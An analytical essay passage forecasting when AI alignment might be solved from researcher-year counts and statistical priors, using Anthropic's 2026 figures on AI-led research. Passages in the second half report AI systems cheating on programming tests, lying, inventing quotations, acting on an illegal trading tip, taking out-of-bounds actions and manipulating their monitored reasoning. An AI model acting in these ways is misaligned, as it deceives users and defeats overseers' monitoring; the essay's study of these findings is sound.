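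The value of an extra agent-hour also depends on how many people are available to check the results. If those people are already fully occupied, ten times as many agents may produce ten times as much unread output. Forecasters therefore need to separate the amount of research labour from the speed of progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* makes the same distinction.

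### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research Claude does, using a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached level 4 in 26% of this work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached level 5 in any of it. At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

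About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety, as did about 12% of the computing power for research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called these shares conservative, because it had counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally.

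These figures allow a very rough estimate of what AI adds. If 12% of the agents work on safety, 3,600 agents are working on it day and night. The table shows what they would contribute in a year at August's level.

| Conversion | Researcher-years added in a year | Total with the 3,400 |
|---|---|---|
| By the time it saves Anthropic's own safety researchers | 14 | 3,400 |
| By cost, at the study's rates | 500 | 3,900 |
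| Hour for hour | 18,500 | 22,000 |

The first row applies Amdahl's law. If Claude did the 26% instantly and people did the other 74% no faster than before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The analyst's list has 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, so this speedup is like hiring another 14. The row's estimate is probably too low, because the list may well undercount Anthropic's staff and Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead.

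The hour-for-hour figure is surely much too high. It would mean that one company's agents do more than five times as much alignment research in a year as people have done in total, even though people still supervise all the agents' work. Many of the 30,000 agents do ordinary engineering, and a share of computing power isn't the same as a share of agents.

A sensible placeholder for the total including AI work is about 4,000 researcher-years, based on cost. It leaves out companies other than Anthropic, but it also assumes a full year at a level Anthropic reached only recently. A better estimate would need data on what the agents' work achieves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that most data come from capability benchmarks, which may not show how much research AI automates or whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety.

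## Does counting effort change forecasts of alignment progress?

Counting effort makes forecasts of alignment progress more optimistic, because the field has grown much faster than most research fields. The size of this effect depends mainly on the choice of prior.

To estimate the chance that researchers will solve alignment in the ten years from the end of 2026, we assume that work on it began in 2000, and that the total researcher-years have grown by 21% a year since then and will continue to do so. The total is now about 3,400, and by the end of 2036 it would be 6.7 times as large. We also assume that everyone would recognise a solution. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, so the percentages calculated from them only illustrate how the priors behave and are not predictions.

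| Prior (illustrative) | Calendar years | Effort, 21% growth | Effort, total grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 28% | 85% | 99% |
| Even spread up to 10 million researcher-years | – | 24% | 58% |
| Davidson's method, first-trial probability 1/100 | 7% | 17% | 34% |
| Davidson's method, first-trial probability 1/300 | 3% | 10% | 21% |

In calendar time, Gott's rule compares the 26 years of failure so far with the 36 years that will have passed by 2036, so the chance of success by then is 1 − 26/36, or about 28%. Measured in effort, the total by 2036 will be 6.7 times the total so far, so the chance is 1 − 1/6.7, or about 85%. Under Davidson's method, a year of 21% growth counts as 4.5 ordinary years, so the 26 years of failure become 118 and the next ten years become 45. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance is 45 ÷ (299 + 118 + 45), or about 10%.

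The even spread gives 24% because growing 6.7-fold covers that share of the orders of magnitude between 3,400 and 10 million researcher-years.

The last column is for a world in which AI systems do most of the research. A hundredfold increase means 340,000 researcher-years, which would take about six and a half years at 1,000 researcher-years a week. AI tools were far from that in late 2025. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) mentions an informal poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. By that measure, the tools made staff about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive.

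A hundredfold increase in labour may also give much less than a hundred times as many chances to solve the problem. One reader replied to Leike that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent researchers to notice it.

### Why the form of the prior matters more than the head count

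A better count of alignment researchers would hardly change the forecast. The previous estimates ranged from 2,600 researcher-years on a narrow definition to 11,000 on the broadest. Over that range, the even spread gives between 23% and 28%, Davidson's method with 1/300 gives between 9% and 10%, and Gott's rule stays at 85%.

Undercounting the field by a constant proportion doesn't change the priors, because they depend on how much the total grows relative to past work. If past and current estimates are both half the true number, correcting them doubles both and leaves the ratio the same.

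The priors give different forecasts because they make different assumptions about how much work is left. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of a solution by the time the total reaches 6,800 researcher-years. The even spread puts that point at about 184,000. Davidson's method puts it at about 31 million with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and at 140 billion with 1/300. As with AGI, a total that large only makes sense if the estimate allows for the possibility that the problem is impossible.

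Gott's rule seems far too hopeful in the other direction. At 21% growth, total effort doubles every 3.6 years, so the rule always gives an even chance of a solution within 3.6 years. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If the number of people interested in a problem grows exponentially until somebody solves it, most of them live near the end, and the median person is one doubling away from the solution. But people in a growing field that never solves its problem would reason the same way.

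A reader of Epoch AI's explainer called Davidson's method "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial, let alone give it a probability. This seems a bit harsh for AGI, where Davidson at least has reference classes, but it's fairer for alignment, since nobody can say which researcher-year was the first real chance to solve it.

A forecaster who can't choose between priors can average them. Davidson recommends giving each a starting weight and then lowering the weight of those that made success by now more likely. If 1/100 and 1/300 start with equal weights, the failure to solve alignment since 2000 changes the weights to 39% and 61%, and the combined chance of success in the next ten years is 13%. If a forecaster using only 1/300 had given a 20% chance in 2000 that alignment is impossible, the 10% in the table would fall to 7%.

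### Start dates and growth rates

People could reasonably choose other start dates. The year 2000 is close to the publication of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Someone who thinks little serious work happened before there were organisations to do it might start in 2010. Someone who thinks research before modern chatbots was about the wrong kind of AI might start at the end of 2022.

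| Start (illustrative) | Gott's rule, calendar years | Davidson's method in effort, 1/300 | Davidson's method in effort, 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28% | 10% | 17% |
| 2010 | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| 2022 | 71% | 12% | 28% |

A later start raises every figure because it excludes years of failure. The effect on Davidson's method is small unless the first-trial probability is high, since at 1/300 the failures barely lower the estimate. Davidson found the same for AGI when he measured effort in researcher-years. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised his central estimate only from 8% to 10%, but raised his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

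The growth rate makes a bigger difference. The next table applies different growth rates to the whole period, past and future, with the start year back at 2000.

| Growth of the total per year (illustrative) | Gott's rule in effort | Even spread | Davidson's method, 1/300 | Davidson's method, 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 34% | 5% | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 61% | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| 21% | 85% | 24% | 10% | 17% |
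| 38% | 96% | 40% | 13% | 20% |

The growth rate in the last row is roughly that of the number of researchers from 2015 to 2025, assuming each organisation started with one person. At 4.3%, Davidson's ordinary rate, his method necessarily gives the same answer as counting calendar years.

If the field stopped growing and continued at 740 researcher-years a year, its estimated rate for 2026, the total would still triple by 2036, because so much of the work so far is recent. The even spread would then give 14% instead of 24%, and Davidson's method with 1/300 would give 6% instead of 10%.

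### Estimating how much of the work is done

All of these priors ignore what alignment researchers have found. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) instead compares alignment with other large problems after the same amount of work on each.

Its totals are rough estimates that the author got from AI models. Steam engine safety took an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years, and boiler inspectors did more than half of that work. Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took an estimated 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years. For alignment so far, the combined range of several estimates is 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a midpoint of about 10,000.

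By around 1870, steam engine safety had received 3,600 person-years of work. Engineers had safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics, and the outline of a solution was visible. Rocketry reached the same total around 1945, when the best rocket was the V-2. In about 1954, after 27,000 person-years, most experts would still have said that a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The author judges that alignment, at a similar total, is less advanced than steam engine safety was but more advanced than rocketry was, and so expects it to need more work than steam engine safety and less than rocketry.

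The author's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or 20% without the routine work. With the midpoint of 10,000, this implies a final total of 50,000 to 100,000 researcher-years, which does fall between steam engines and Apollo. The next step is to project five years ahead:

| Growth of the field | Total after five years | If 10% done now | If 20% done now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 2.5 times | 25% done | 50% done |
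| 50% a year | 4 times | 40% done | 80% done |

This arithmetic is also illustrative and assumes that progress is proportional to researcher-years. If researchers get in each other's way (λ = 0.5 in Jones's equation), five years of 20% growth would take the field from 10% to 16%, or from 20% to 32%. The final stretch may also be slow, as the author points out, because much of safety engineering consists of gradually reducing small chances of failure.

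Estimating the fraction done is sensible, since it uses the evidence that the priors leave out. But the forecast is then only as accurate as the gut feeling about that fraction. Someone who thought alignment was 1% done could use the same totals and growth and expect it to be 2.5% done in five years.

The comparison also assumes that most current work counts. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, people who place alignment in the same class as P versus NP tend to believe that much of today's research won't help to control superhuman AI, and that the field needs an abstract advance that very few people are working on. If that advance has to come from agent foundations, the relevant total is about 165 researcher-years, and eight people would add another 80 in ten years. The even spread up to 10 million researcher-years then gives less than a 4% chance of solving alignment in that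 time, however much the rest of the field grows. The choice of which work to count therefore affects the forecast far more than any error in counting the field as a whole.

### Is slow progress what we should expect from so little work?

By one estimate, about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, up from perhaps five a decade earlier. Some people argued that the lack of progress was no reason to despair, because most important discoveries take far more work than had been done so far. They added that researchers are bad at judging how close they are to a discovery. For example, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away just two years before he helped build the first aeroplane.

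The first half of this argument is right. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's method applied to effort gives a 75% chance that alignment would still be unsolved at the end of 2022. Even with 1/100, it gives 50%. Alignment remaining unsolved was quite likely on either view, so it is only weak evidence about which view is correct.

This doesn't mean alignment is easier than the pessimists think. The people who made the argument didn't expect a quick solution either, and thought the field probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. Ten thousand people working for thirty years is 300,000 researcher-years, and at 21% annual growth the total would reach that in about 2050.

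Wright's mistake also gives less reason for optimism than it seems to, because experts who can't tell that success is two years away presumably can't tell if it is two centuries away either.

### Fatal mistakes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think that counting years or researchers misses the main danger. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the book's website, they write that humanity would probably solve the problem without much trouble if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). But they think it would very likely settle on a wrong theory, even with three hundred years, if it had no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

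Some people cite astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes around the Earth and changed their minds only after Galileo saw moons going around Jupiter. They argue that scientists often reach a false consensus that evidence later corrects, but that with superintelligence, the evidence would be a catastrophe that left no one alive to correct the theory.

This objection applies to every prior in this section, because Laplace's sunrise rule and the rules derived from it assume that researchers can try again after a failure. If failing the first real test can be fatal, more work improves the odds of passing it but doesn't give researchers a second attempt.

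If the priors describe how soon researchers will have a solution they believe in, we must multiply that probability by the chance that the solution works. For example, if the chance of having such a solution within ten years is 24%, and half of such solutions would turn out to be wrong, the chance of having a correct one is 12%. We can't learn whether the share of wrong solutions is 5%, 50% or 95% by counting researcher-years.

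How much of this to accept depends on whether we can learn enough about stronger systems by testing weaker ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in alignment methods, argues that researchers can practise on "model organisms", models they have deliberately made misaligned. Researchers can fail with these as often as they like. In *Will we get alignment by default?*, a debate between two researchers, one side expects each generation of AI to help align the next. The other replies that there may be only one chance, and that current methods are too weak to scale. Practising on weak models is useful, but it can't settle whether alignment methods will work on stronger ones, because Yudkowsky and Soares worry about behaviour that appears only in much smarter systems.

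### The 2026 dispute over whether alignment is nearly solved

Some researchers now think most alignment work is done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He made that estimate assuming no further progress on alignment.

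In *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?*, Garriga-Alonso says he thinks that as companies have trained models harder to achieve goals, the models have mostly become better at doing what developers intend. In one experiment, an AI trading agent acted on an illegal tip when its managers put it under pressure, but it almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour. In another, training a model with a lie detector cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He also points out that nobody has seen a model plotting to take over the world, even though researchers can read models' reasoning. He concludes that present tools will probably be enough, though people should keep using them and watch for warning signs.

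Readers disputed some of the evidence. One cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when told not to. Another showed a model inventing quotations from a document it couldn't read. Garriga-Alonso saw this mainly as a reliability problem, but said it had changed his mind a bit.

The critics agree with some of this. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. Leike reports that models improved a lot during 2025 in automated audits, in which one AI tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. In Anthropic's tests, a few simple changes to training essentially eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, in which models acting on their own turn against the people they work for.

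They disagree about how far this success will extend to more capable models. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks where it's hard to say what a good answer is, and made little progress. Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, also expect the real difficulty to come with superhuman systems.

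Events since then favour the critics somewhat. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he also discusses an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of bounds. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This is one executive's judgement, but it goes against his company's commercial interest, and he can see more of the evidence than most people.

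The optimists believe that alignment requires not much more total effort than people have already put in. Leike's position is compatible with that for today's models, but implies that much of the past effort went into an easier problem. Greenblatt gives effort the largest role. He thinks that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety work.

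### There is no agreed test for a solution

Researchers can draw a survival curve for conjectures only because mathematicians usually agree on which ones are still open. Alignment has no agreed test for whether it has been solved, so a ten-year forecast has no clear meaning until somebody specifies what would count as a solution.

The possible tests vary widely in difficulty. Leike says the job is only to build an automated alignment researcher that people can trust, not to align superintelligence directly. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, says in Transformer's article that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the level of safety we accept from nuclear reactors. A forecaster could give Leike's test a high chance of being met and Russell's almost none without contradicting either of them.

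One reply is to forecast narrower milestones that people can check, such as a given score on an audit that the developers didn't design. This works, but the milestones people can check now are mostly the easier ones.

A second reply is to forecast how fast failures become rarer, rather than when someone will find a single solution. If, for illustration, each doubling of total effort halves the failure rate, making systems a million times safer takes 20 doublings, or 73 years at 21% growth. If each doubling cuts the failure rate tenfold, it takes six doublings, or 22 years. Nobody has measured how much each doubling reduces failures in alignment, although this would be more useful than another count of researchers. It would also suit a field in which, as in most safety engineering, people add precautions one at a time and never prove a theorem that completes the work.

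### The problem changes as AI improves

Unlike a conjecture, which stays the same while people work on it, the alignment problem may be solved for one generation of models and need a different solution for the next. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the field had about 300 technical researchers, gives the standard reason, which is that current techniques depend on human supervision and people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

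The change can also make the problem easier. Researchers once worried about how to write down human values in a form that a machine could use. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* explains that this worry has mostly gone away because language models learned a great deal about those values from text. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that the field has arguably already passed the point where human supervision is enough, and that alignment has kept improving. Models have shown little sign of scheming together, so researchers can use some models to monitor others.

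That may not last. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it and partly because they can do more without writing anything down.

An effort-based prior can account for this better by letting the total effort required grow than by discounting old work. Discounting raises the estimated chance of a solution when it should lower it. If only half of the 3,400 researcher-years are relevant to future systems and all future work is, Gott's rule gives 92% instead of 85%, because less past failure counts against success. Suppose instead that the required total grows, while the total effort spent doubles every 3.6 years. If the requirement doubles every five years, the field slowly catches up. If it doubles every three, the field falls further behind each year, even though the field is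 growing fast and solving some problems.

### Should we count the ratio of alignment to capabilities?

Work on making AI more capable is also growing, and it brings forward the date by which alignment has to be ready. Perhaps forecasts should therefore track the ratio of alignment effort to capabilities effort.

Alignment might instead succeed when this ratio passes some unknown level, in which case Gott's rule applies to the ratio rather than the total. If alignment effort grows by 21% a year and capabilities effort by 11% (Davidson's figure for AI research), the ratio grows 2.4-fold in ten years. The chance of success in that time is then 58%, compared with 85% when the rule is applied to the total. If both grow by 21%, the ratio never rises and the chance is zero. These numbers are also illustrative, but under this assumption a fast-growing field could make no progress.

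The little data available comes from Anthropic's sample week in July 2026, when safety's share of computing power was about twice as high in research done by AI as in AI research overall. If AI did all the research and divided computing power the same way, the ratio of safety to everything else would roughly double. This is encouraging, but the data covers only one company for one week.

The ratio is also unreliable because alignment and capabilities research are hard to separate. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. Pachocki agrees that the two are intertwined and gives two examples. Training models on human feedback was an alignment method that made the first AI assistants possible, while monitoring a model's reasoning became possible only after capabilities researchers had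 built models that reason in words. If the same researcher-year can count as both, the ratio depends mostly on how the person estimating it classifies the work.

It may be easier to compare results than effort. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* claims that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. Its graphs are drawn from intuition. Pachocki also worries that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

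Another version of the ratio, called the alignment tax, is the number of years it would take to build AGI that we are 95% confident is safe, divided by the number of years it will take to build AGI the way things are going. One writer thinks the leading companies act as if the tax were about 1.1 to 1.5, while many of the most worried researchers expect 2 or more. If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, a tax of 1.5 means that building it with that confidence would take five years longer.

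Those years could come from slowing capabilities work. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* doubts that a pause is practical, or that governments would use the time well. Under the same illustrative assumptions, extending the ten years to fifteen raises the estimate from 24% to 36% with the even spread, and from 10% to 14% with Davidson's method using 1/300.
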